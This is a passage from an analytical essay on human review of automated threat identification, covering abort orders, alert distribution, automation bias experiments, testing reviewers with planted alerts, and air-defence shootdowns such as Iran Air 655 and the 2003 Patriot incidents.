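An order can arrive and still fail because its words have two meanings, as "stop" did at Stockwell. Ambiguous wording also contributed to the collision of two jumbo jets on a foggy runway in Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people. As one of them began to roll, its co-pilot radioed "we are now at take-off", and the controller apparently thought the aircraft was waiting in position. He replied "OK" and then told the crew to stand by, but a simultaneous radio call garbled the instruction to stand by.

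Controllers and pilots now use the word "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission to take off. To cancel permission, controllers use fixed phrases that don't resemble the one that grants it. A controller tells an aircraft that hasn't moved to "hold position", and the pilot answers "holding". If the aircraft is already rolling, the controller says "stop immediately", and the pilot answers "stopping".

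The pilot's answer is a short form of *read-back*, in which the receiver repeats an order and the sender listens for mistakes. A plain "OK" or "received" shows only that a message arrived. Read-back catches misheard words, but a driver can correctly repeat an order that was based on a photograph of the wrong man.

Police orders also have to convey how sure the sender is, because officers who have to decide how close to go and whether to draw a weapon will otherwise guess. For the hatchback, the control room might say:

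> Abort the box. Keep following him and do not stop him. An officer who saw his face says he is not the wanted man. Lead car, read back.

The first two sentences give the action and the fallback. The third gives the evidence and its source, which is more useful than "low confidence" because a driver who has also had a good look at the man can say if he disagrees.

At Kenwood, a dispatcher could have told one patrol car that camera software had flagged an object in a student's hand, that safety staff had cancelled the alert and that the principal was still worried. An officer who heard that would probably have walked over and asked about the object. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a compliance blog post, the inspector general's report says the principal's text to the resource officer called the object "maybe not" a gun, a detail missing from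 the Banner's account. If that is accurate, she passed on her doubt, but it was lost somewhere between the resource officer and the patrol cars.

Read-back takes several seconds, so whether officers should wait for it depends on the order. They should wait for it before acting on an order to use force, if there is time. An order to abort should take effect as soon as anyone hears it, with the read-back afterwards, because wrongly delaying an arrest usually does less harm than wrongly completing it. The team should not use the word "abort" for anything else, so that officers can act on it even if it is the only word they hear.

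### Fifteen recipients or three

Sending an alert to many people has some advantages. If the designated reviewer is unavailable, someone else can see the alert. If a reviewer dismisses a real gun, a second person may catch the mistake. People in the building can also lock doors or look at the student directly.

The case for sending an alert to few people is that each recipient could act on it after everyone else has stopped. Suppose a school system gets 4,380 alerts a year, based on Engel's 12 a day, and 20 of them show a real gun. Any recipient can send the police, and each independently dismisses one real gun in ten and wrongly calls the police about one harmless alert in 10,000. Apart from the 12 a day, these figures are invented.

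| People who can send the police | Real guns missed per year | Needless police calls per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 15 | almost none | 6.5 |

The second reviewer is clearly worth having. Going from three reviewers to 15 prevents one missed gun in about 50 years and adds about five needless police calls every year. Even if one missed gun is as bad as 1,000 needless calls, the best number of reviewers is five. The true best number is probably lower, because reviewers looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, so each extra one catches less than is assumed in the table.

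Alerting more people can't help when the software doesn't detect a gun, either. According to CBS News, the same detection system missed a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

A long list did not make the response at Kenwood faster either. The three reviewers finished within two minutes, and the principal contacted the resource officer 11 minutes after that. Had the gun been real, the reviewers would have called the police long before she did. One evening is little evidence about speed in general, and she might have responded first on a night when the safety office was slow.

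The choice is easier if receiving an alert doesn't by itself give someone the power to send the police. The school system already said its notifications to other administrators were "for awareness purposes", but it sent them the same alarming picture it sent the reviewers. A principal could instead get a message once the reviewers have decided, telling her either to lock the doors or that there is nothing to do. If they haven't decided within two minutes, the app could send her the picture and ask her to look for the student herself, since she may be the only person close enough to see what is in his hand.

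## What human reviewers catch and how to test them

At Kenwood, three reviewers needed about two minutes to see that the software was wrong. Experiments on how often reviewers catch such errors have had mixed results. An organisation can measure how often its own staff catch them, but this takes more trials than most people would guess.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, such as sending officers after a misread number plate, and errors of omission, such as ignoring a man with a gun because the camera raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right, as when an operator lets an armed robber board a ferry despite a correct alert because he believes the software is always wrong about blue cars.

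The same operator can do both in one shift, and training that corrects one may not correct the other, so a test has to measure them separately.

Earlier research suggests that both will be common. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate their knowledge. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, and judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

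### Cadets, civilians and ten aircraft

Hardly any of this work involved soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The comparison group was 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. Then either an AI or a human analyst gave them advice, and they could keep or change their answer. Participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (high confidence) or was still being tested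 (low confidence). Half the advice was wrong. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and were told that the team could not reach them.

Cadets changed their answer after 14% of the advice they received, and members of the public after 23%. The paper's breakdown by type of advice has lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

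The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time on high-confidence advice and 4.6% on low-confidence advice, but whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) hardly mattered. Among the public, neither difference was statistically significant. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A commander who labels an untested system high-confidence could therefore mislead cadets more than civilians.

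The researchers measured the two errors using only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias) | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (algorithm aversion) | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

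In these figures, the cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public but about the same algorithm aversion. Both groups seem far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

However, the table's percentages seem to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, even though automation bias is possible only in the half where the advice was wrong. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. If so, people given wrong advice followed it at about twice the rate in the table. The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between the groups, gives 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

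Doubling the algorithm aversion figure in the same way gives about 90%, which is hard to believe. Correct advice contradicts only people whose first answer was wrong, and the cadets had classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count probably includes everyone whose first answer was right and who had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answer. The experiment is decent evidence about automation bias but weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

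It is also uncertain whether military training explains the cadets' advantage. They were much better at the task to begin with, while the public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that AI lessons made the difference. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys.

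A reviewer at work would probably do worse than the cadets' 8.3%. An adviser that is wrong half the time keeps people on their guard, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that a usually accurate one does not. The cadets also hadn't been awake all night, as a reviewer may have been. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no second chance to answer.

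### Noticing an error and doing something about it

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, among which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there and 40% of those in which it overlooked something.

The experts did very little about what they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct rating, so errors made them only slightly more likely to revise. Sometimes the expert's own rating was already right and needed no revision. But the gap between noticing and acting matters in threat response, because an operator who doubts an alert but says nothing doesn't help the officers walking towards the car.

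*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (November 2026) describes a person working with a group of AI agents on X-ray experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors in three successive experiments. These rates are low, but the person often caught a different kind of error. The agents tended to diagnose problems through code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense, such as a crystal orientation the software had calculated from data without valid peaks. The person also made some errors, mostly slips and misread statuses.

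Neither study involved danger, and the X-ray work covers only three experiments. Still, it seems safer to plan for a catch rate well below half than for the near-perfect rate assumed in many procedures.

### The dispute over late review

In the Modern War Institute essay, Michael Santoro argues against last-moment overrides with the example of soldiers looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. They have to judge each white van by its movements, its timing and how far its behaviour departs from local habits. Santoro says that if those cues are regular enough for a soldier to use, engineers can put them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He concludes that effort should go into design and planning, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is drifting instead of second-guessing single decisions.

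Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 worried that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Watching for drift is useful but slow. If a system's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, it makes about one extra mistake in every twelve engagements. Operators would need to see dozens of engagements before they could be sure of the change, and several people may be dead by then.

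The opposing view is that only a person on the spot notices what nobody built the system to detect. Ramos (2026) defends this view in *We Shot the Wrong People* with a story about his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon of Rangers, elite American infantry, was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

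Ramos thinks an AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. He would let machines select and attack targets by themselves in the open ocean or high in the air, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he believes software lacks the judgment to tell these apart.

His story doesn't support that conclusion very well. The people on the spot were experienced and had several sources that all agreed, but they were wrong. This is close to what Santoro would predict. It also shows a risk in counting confirmations. If the snipers and the machine-gunners had heard about the intercepts before they looked, the intercepts and the two groups' reports were not three independent pieces of evidence, because each group expected to see the enemy.

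Stanislav Petrov is a better example for Ramos's side. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that watched for American nuclear missiles. As Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts, tensions were dangerously high. President Reagan had announced a missile defence programme that spring, and three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A computerised warning system reported an American launch, then several more. Petrov did not pass the warnings on as an attack, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered them.

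Petrov had information beyond the satellite data. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also had minutes rather than seconds to decide. His case doesn't contradict Santoro's argument, which is about operators who have almost no time and no more information than the system.

People also remember Petrov because he was right. An officer who dismissed a true warning would be an argument against human override, and one who passed on a false warning that his superiors then dismissed would probably never become famous. Single cases show that a human override can work, but not how often it does.

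### What a mediocre reviewer is worth

Even a poor reviewer may be worth having, depending on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the reviewer rejects 44% of wrong identifications and 10% of right ones, as in the teaching-video study. Let x be the share of the system's identifications that are wrong, and assume the same losses as at the ferry port.

If the team would otherwise arrest the driver, and a rejection means letting him go, each error the reviewer catches saves a loss of 20. Each right identification the reviewer rejects adds 95, because letting the robber go costs 100 and arresting him costs 5. The reviewer does more good than harm when:

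0.44 × 20 × x > 0.10 × 95 × (1 − x)

This holds when x is above about 52%. If a rejection instead means keeping the barrier down, each caught error reduces the loss by 17 and each mistaken rejection adds 10, so the reviewer is worthwhile at a much lower error rate. If the team would otherwise shoot, and killing a harmless person counts as a loss of 1,000, the reviewer is worthwhile at almost any error rate.

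| If nobody objects | If the reviewer rejects the identification | The reviewer helps if the system is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Let go | 52% |
| Arrest | Contain | 12% |
| Shoot | Contain | 0.2% |

Santoro may be right that a late override is least reliable when the harm is permanent, but it can still be most valuable then. Even if time pressure cut the reviewer's catch rate from 44% to 5%, the last threshold would rise only to about 2%. This calculation leaves out the harm from the reviewer's delay and assumes that containment works. Often no containment works against an incoming missile, so Santoro's case is much stronger there.

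### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The sides disagree about things researchers could measure, such as how many errors a late reviewer catches using the same data as the machine and how many fatal errors are of a kind the designers did not foresee.

An experiment could use several hundred recorded incidents in which the truth later came out. Some reviewers would get only the system's inputs, and others would also get information from the scene, such as a live view from a window or a call to someone nearby. Half of each group would have ten seconds to decide, and half would have two minutes. The system's errors would include familiar types, such as a misread plate, and types new to the system. If Santoro is right, the ten-second reviewers should catch few errors, even unfamiliar ones, and overturn many correct identifications, whether or not they have information from the scene.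 If Ramos is right, reviewers with that information should do clearly better than those without it, especially on the unfamiliar errors.

A fair comparison for Santoro's proposal would also include a fifth arrangement, in which staff spend the same number of hours rechecking the data and settings beforehand. That might have prevented a mistake like the school strike at Minab, which was likely caused by outdated data. A late reviewer reading the same list would probably have missed it.

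Each arrangement should be judged by how often it leads to action against the wrong target. CNA, an American defence research organisation, argued in a 2018 study of U.S. operations that international talks on autonomous weapons should focus on reducing mistaken engagements rather than on human control itself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They want several layers of oversight, with some people correcting single outputs in real time and others reviewing results over weeks to retrain or redesign the system. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so.

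No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with lethal decisions. Until one does, it is sensible for organisations to spend on both and to test the reviewers they already have.

### Three tests

Supervisors can test reviewers by mixing **hidden false alarms** into their ordinary work. At the port, a supervisor might add a few alerts each shift in which the photographed plate differs from the listed one by a single character. These alerts should come from real past mistakes so that they look like the rest of the queue. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when.

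The supervisor must also keep planted alerts from reaching armed responders. At Kenwood, a cancelled alert still brought armed police, so nobody should rely on a follow-up message to prevent this. The control-room software can give a planted alert a hidden mark that blocks dispatch and notifies the supervisor at once if the reviewer escalates it.

Reviewers who learn that planted alerts are always false may start to dismiss every doubtful alert, so the supervisor needs to plant some true matches too. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

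Trainers should test reviewers with known-wrong recommendations in a training room, where they can control what the reviewer sees. The errors should cover the person's identity, what he is holding and whether the record is still valid, because a reviewer who is good at faces may never think to check whether a warrant is still active. Some of the wrong recommendations should carry a high stated confidence.

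In part of the test, reviewers should write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Otherwise the trainer can't tell whether the machine's advice changed their answer. For example, a reviewer who followed wrong advice looks the same as one who would have made the mistake unaided. The trainer should also record what reviewers do about the errors they notice, because the teaching-video experts noticed many errors without changing their ratings.

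*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that oversight training needs to include known-wrong cases. It also says that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career, as it can when managers reward the number of cases a reviewer clears. A reviewer rewarded this way might do well in training and still approve everything on a busy afternoon.

**Timed drills with interrupted communications** test everyone from the reviewer to the officers. A colleague plays the driver of the blue hatchback, and officers without live weapons set off to arrest him. At an unpredictable moment, the control room receives a report that he is the wrong man. In the earlier example, the operator had 15 seconds to call the officers back. In some runs, the drill leader cuts the radio or talks over the message. The team passes if the officers turn back in time or, when nothing gets through, follow the abort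 card's instructions for silence.

The slow runs matter more than the average, because a team can average 10 seconds and still miss the 15-second deadline in a fifth of its arrests. An announced drill at ten in the morning will also give better times than a real arrest in the evening while the inspector is at dinner, so some drills should happen at that hour.

### How many trials are enough

If a reviewer makes an error with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 trials without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

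With 30 trials the same calculation gives only "below about 10%". A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Trials, all without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clean score in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who fails one case in 20 on average has a better than one-in-five chance of getting through 30 trials without a mistake. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 470 trials in total, with no further failures.

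Reviewers can complete this many trials when the planted alerts are hidden false alarms. If five reviewers each see three per shift, the port has its 300 trials after 20 shifts. But the result describes the five reviewers as a group. Each has done only 60 trials, so a perfect score shows only that the reviewer fails less than about 5% of the time. With 30 reviewers doing ten trials each, a reviewer who fails one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of having no failures.

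The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials are independent. Three hundred variations on a misread license plate are closer to one trial repeated 300 times, and they provide no evidence about whether reviewers catch expired warrants. Trials from a single quiet week also can't show how reviewers perform in a busier month such as August.

Full drills take too long for this, since 300 of them at ten minutes each would occupy an arrest team for 50 hours. It makes more sense to use a few dozen drills to find faults, and to test the parts of the process that are quick to test, such as the screen and the radio link, hundreds of times. But multiplying the results together will make the whole process look safer than it is if one cause, such as a power cut, can break several parts at once.

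### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers like to cite the override rate, the share of the machine's identifications that reviewers reject, because it costs nothing to collect. A low rate might mean that the system is excellent. It might equally mean that nobody is checking. All three of these control rooms have an override rate of 2%:

| | Identifications that are wrong | Wrong ones the reviewer rejects | Right ones the reviewer rejects |
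|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert reviewer | 2% | All | None |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 20% | One in ten | None |
| Perfect system, careless reviewer | None | – | 2% |

A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. Reviewers may reject half of the system's decisions because half are wrong, or because they no longer trust any of them.

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members. Keating cites *+972 Magazine*'s account that personnel early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think an early claim that operators had only seconds for each decision was probably incorrect, and that what mattered was the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. A record of very few overrides would fit either account. If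 commanders had knowingly accepted a 10% error rate, operators who approved nearly everything were carrying out a policy, and criticism should be directed at that policy.

Once hidden tests have measured how often reviewers reject wrong and right identifications, the override rate can be used to estimate how often the system is wrong. Suppose the port's reviewers reject 50% of wrong identifications and 1% of right ones in tests with planted alerts, and override 2% of all identifications. If x is the share of identifications that are wrong, then 0.50x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.02, which makes x about 2%. The system is roughly as accurate as the override rate suggested, but reviewers miss half of its errors. If they had caught only 10% of wrong identifications in the tests, the same override rate would imply that about 11% of identifications were wrong.

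### Who would run the tests

Planting the alerts and counting the results takes staff, and the Pentagon is short of the people it appointed for related work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the U.S. Government Accountability Office on 14 October, describes the Responsible AI Division in the office of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Officials told the auditors that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

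The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). That month officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. They told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

The Pentagon doesn't expect three people to test 378 systems. Its plan leaves most of the work to the armed services and agencies, with the central office providing guidance. But that guidance has suffered too. Military Times reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council where the services share what they learn did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

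The vacancies make it less likely that one service learns from another's mistakes, but they don't show that any particular system is badly tested, since a service may have good testers of its own. GAO recommended that the department address the staffing needs and give the council defined responsibilities and a regular schedule. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, according to KJZZ.

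## Air defence: identifying an aircraft in minutes or seconds

An air defence crew can't hold an aircraft in place while they check its identity, and if it is coming to attack, every second of checking brings it closer. Holding fire on an attacker and firing on a harmless aircraft have both killed people. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The United States then told its captains there that they could fire without being shot at first, and a little over a year later one of them shot down an airliner.

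### What a crew can know about a track

Radar gives the crew a *track*, a series of detections that a computer has joined into one moving object. A track has a position, a course, a speed and usually a height, but the crew has to work out what the object is. The main tool for this is *identification friend or foe*, or IFF. The crew's equipment sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically with a code. Military aircraft have several modes of their own, one of them encrypted, and share a civil mode with airliners.

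Every kind of evidence about an aircraft's identity has a weakness, and a hostile pilot can exploit several of these weaknesses. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Iranian military aircraft sent every kind of identification code and at times followed civil air routes.

| Evidence | Why it can mislead |
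|---|---|
| Encrypted military reply | A correct one is strong evidence of a friend, but silence may mean an airliner or a broken transponder |
| Other military codes | The crew needs the current codes, and has to be sure which aircraft replied |
| Civil code | Any aircraft can send one |
| Speed, height, climb or descent | An airliner that has just taken off is low and slow, like some attackers |
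| Position in an air corridor | Corridors covered at least half of the Gulf in 1988, so an attacker could easily be in one |
| Timetable, or word from air traffic control | Flights leave late, and the crew may have no link to the controllers |
| Radar signals from the aircraft | A fighter can fly with its radar off |
| Answer to a radio challenge | The pilot may not be listening, or may not realise that the call is for him |
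| A look from another aircraft | It is the best evidence, but somebody has to be near enough to look |

### Weapons free, tight and hold

American and NATO commanders decide in advance what crews should do about an aircraft they can't identify, by issuing one of three weapons control orders:

- *Weapons free*: crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: crews may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile.
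- *Weapons hold*: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Under weapons free, crews may fire at an unidentified aircraft, which is reasonable only where hardly any friendly or civil aircraft are flying. Under weapons tight, they treat an unidentified aircraft as harmless until there is evidence against it. Under weapons hold, they may not fire at an aircraft just because they have firmly identified it as hostile.

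A crew that believes it is under attack may fire in self-defence under any of the three orders, so one wrong identification can lead it to fire even under the strictest one. The captain who shot down the airliner in 1988 fired in self-defence, and so did the crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The Iranian crew that shot down an airliner in 2020 fired without the order to fire that it needed.

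### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

The USS *Vincennes* was a cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil airlines shared with the Iranian military. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the Independence Day weekend. Seven minutes after the Airbus took off, the *Vincennes* destroyed it with two missiles, killing some 290 people.

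Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time and range | What the crew did | What else was known | What was still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47, 47 miles | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" | It is sending a civil code, 6760 | Call air traffic control, though the ship had few suitable radios |
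| 06:49, 40 miles | The first warning goes out, on a military frequency | An Iranian patrol plane, challenged a minute earlier, had answered and promised to keep away | Address the aircraft by its code on the civil frequency |
| 06:50, 34 miles | The identification supervisor reports a military code that Iranian F-14s used | A second operator repeats the query and gets only a civil code | Take the "F-14" label off the main screen |
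| 06:51, 28 miles | Captain Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away | An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him | Ask the frigate *Sides*, where operators took it for a civil flight |
| 06:52, 20 miles | Rogers lets his own limit pass and points a fire-control radar at the aircraft | It is climbing through about 10,000 feet | Keep waiting |
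| 06:53, about 15 miles | An operator starts to report that it is descending | The ship's data show it climbing past 11,000 feet | Read the height off a console |
| 06:54, 10 miles | The missiles leave the ship | It is at 12,950 feet and climbing | Nothing realistic |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's equipment picked up replies from an area that did not move with the track he had selected. He left it on Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds, and signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code.

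Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. The operator's screen would have shown the height rising. He may have read out the falling range as if it were the height. The Navy's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that someone who is certain he is watching an attack unconsciously distorts the data to match that belief. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, because he trusted the men who made them. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't display height.

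Rogers would hold fire only if the aircraft turned away, but an airliner pilot who hadn't heard the warnings would not know to turn. The inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy with his climb to monitor the emergency frequency. The warnings described an aircraft by its course, speed and position, which did not make clear which aircraft was being warned. The last warning did include the transponder code, 6760, but the *Sides* sent it in the final minute or so.

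His silence was therefore weak evidence. If 80% of climbing airliners and 95% of attackers failed to answer such a warning, silence would raise a 10% probability of an attack to only about 12%. It looked like stronger evidence because, in the previous month, American ships had issued 150 challenges in the area, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But more than 1,000 airliners crossed the Gulf every week, nearly all without a challenge.

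The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who ran American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and issued the adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors made little difference because, even without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The defence secretary withdrew the letter.

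Crowe's argument is a fair defence of Rogers but a serious criticism of the rules. If Crowe was right, an airliner that left that airport late, during a sea battle, and did not answer the radio was likely to be shot down even if the operators read their screens correctly. Fogarty was less sure, and his inquiry says Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The captain of the *Sides*, with a similar radar picture, judged the aircraft no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

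In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside the corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq its main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which allows a rough sequence:

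1. Before take-off, ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted transponder, and it passed. Nobody had to test it again in the air, where a check would probably have revealed the fault.
2. There is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed, in a way that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for aircraft with a dead transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew.
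3. The Tornado flew home at the published speeds and heights. The people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries stood, so it started its descent in front of one.
4. The Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them.
5. The Patriot crew sent a query and got no reply. They had not loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft were using, perhaps because their communications equipment was still on its way from America. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
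6. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

The crew's only chance to abort came at the last step, which required no new information. Patriot training discouraged waiting. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets, but crew training did not include this. Hawley calls the result automation bias and attributes it more to designers, trainers and commanders than to the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

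On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The computer had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. A military investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries were involved (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

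Coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made such errors likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. American Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two were 18% of the 11 targets they fired on in the whole campaign. The other nine were all ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only target they shot down after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile.

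Taken alone, that record suggests the self-defence setting did only harm, although nobody could have known beforehand that no such missile would appear. The British inquiry took the more modest view that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

### Ukraine International flight 752, 8 January 2020

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. It put its air defences on high alert in case the United States struck back, perhaps with cruise missiles, but kept its airspace open. The military had to approve each departure before the airliner started its engines, and several airliners left Tehran safely.

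Ukraine International flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, had this approval and took off at 06:12 with 176 people on board. In their final 2021 report, Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the shootdown that followed to a mobile short-range missile unit near the city. The crew had moved their vehicle during the night and had not realigned its radar with north, which left every bearing wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

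The operator took the aircraft for an incoming threat and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His procedures did not allow him to fire without an order if he could not reach the centre. He launched a missile less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and a second about 30 seconds later. Everyone on board died.

Several things could have stopped this. Closing the airspace would have kept the 737 on the ground. If the crew had checked the alignment against any known airliner, they could have found the error hours earlier. Air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was, so a working link to the command centre would probably have identified it within seconds. The last safeguard was the rule that silence means "do not fire". The rule was good, but nothing in the equipment enforced it, so one frightened man could break it.

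This account comes from Iran, which fired the missiles and denied responsibility for three days. Ukraine and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, rejected the final report as incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shooting was premeditated, but blamed Iran's military and civil authorities for the decisions that led to it. The misaligned radar is a plausible explanation, though outsiders have not been able to examine the unit or question its crew freely.

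### Losses since 2024

More recent cases involve military aircraft with modern transponders. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending ships in the Red Sea against missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement when it fired at two Super Hornets from its own carrier group. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other.

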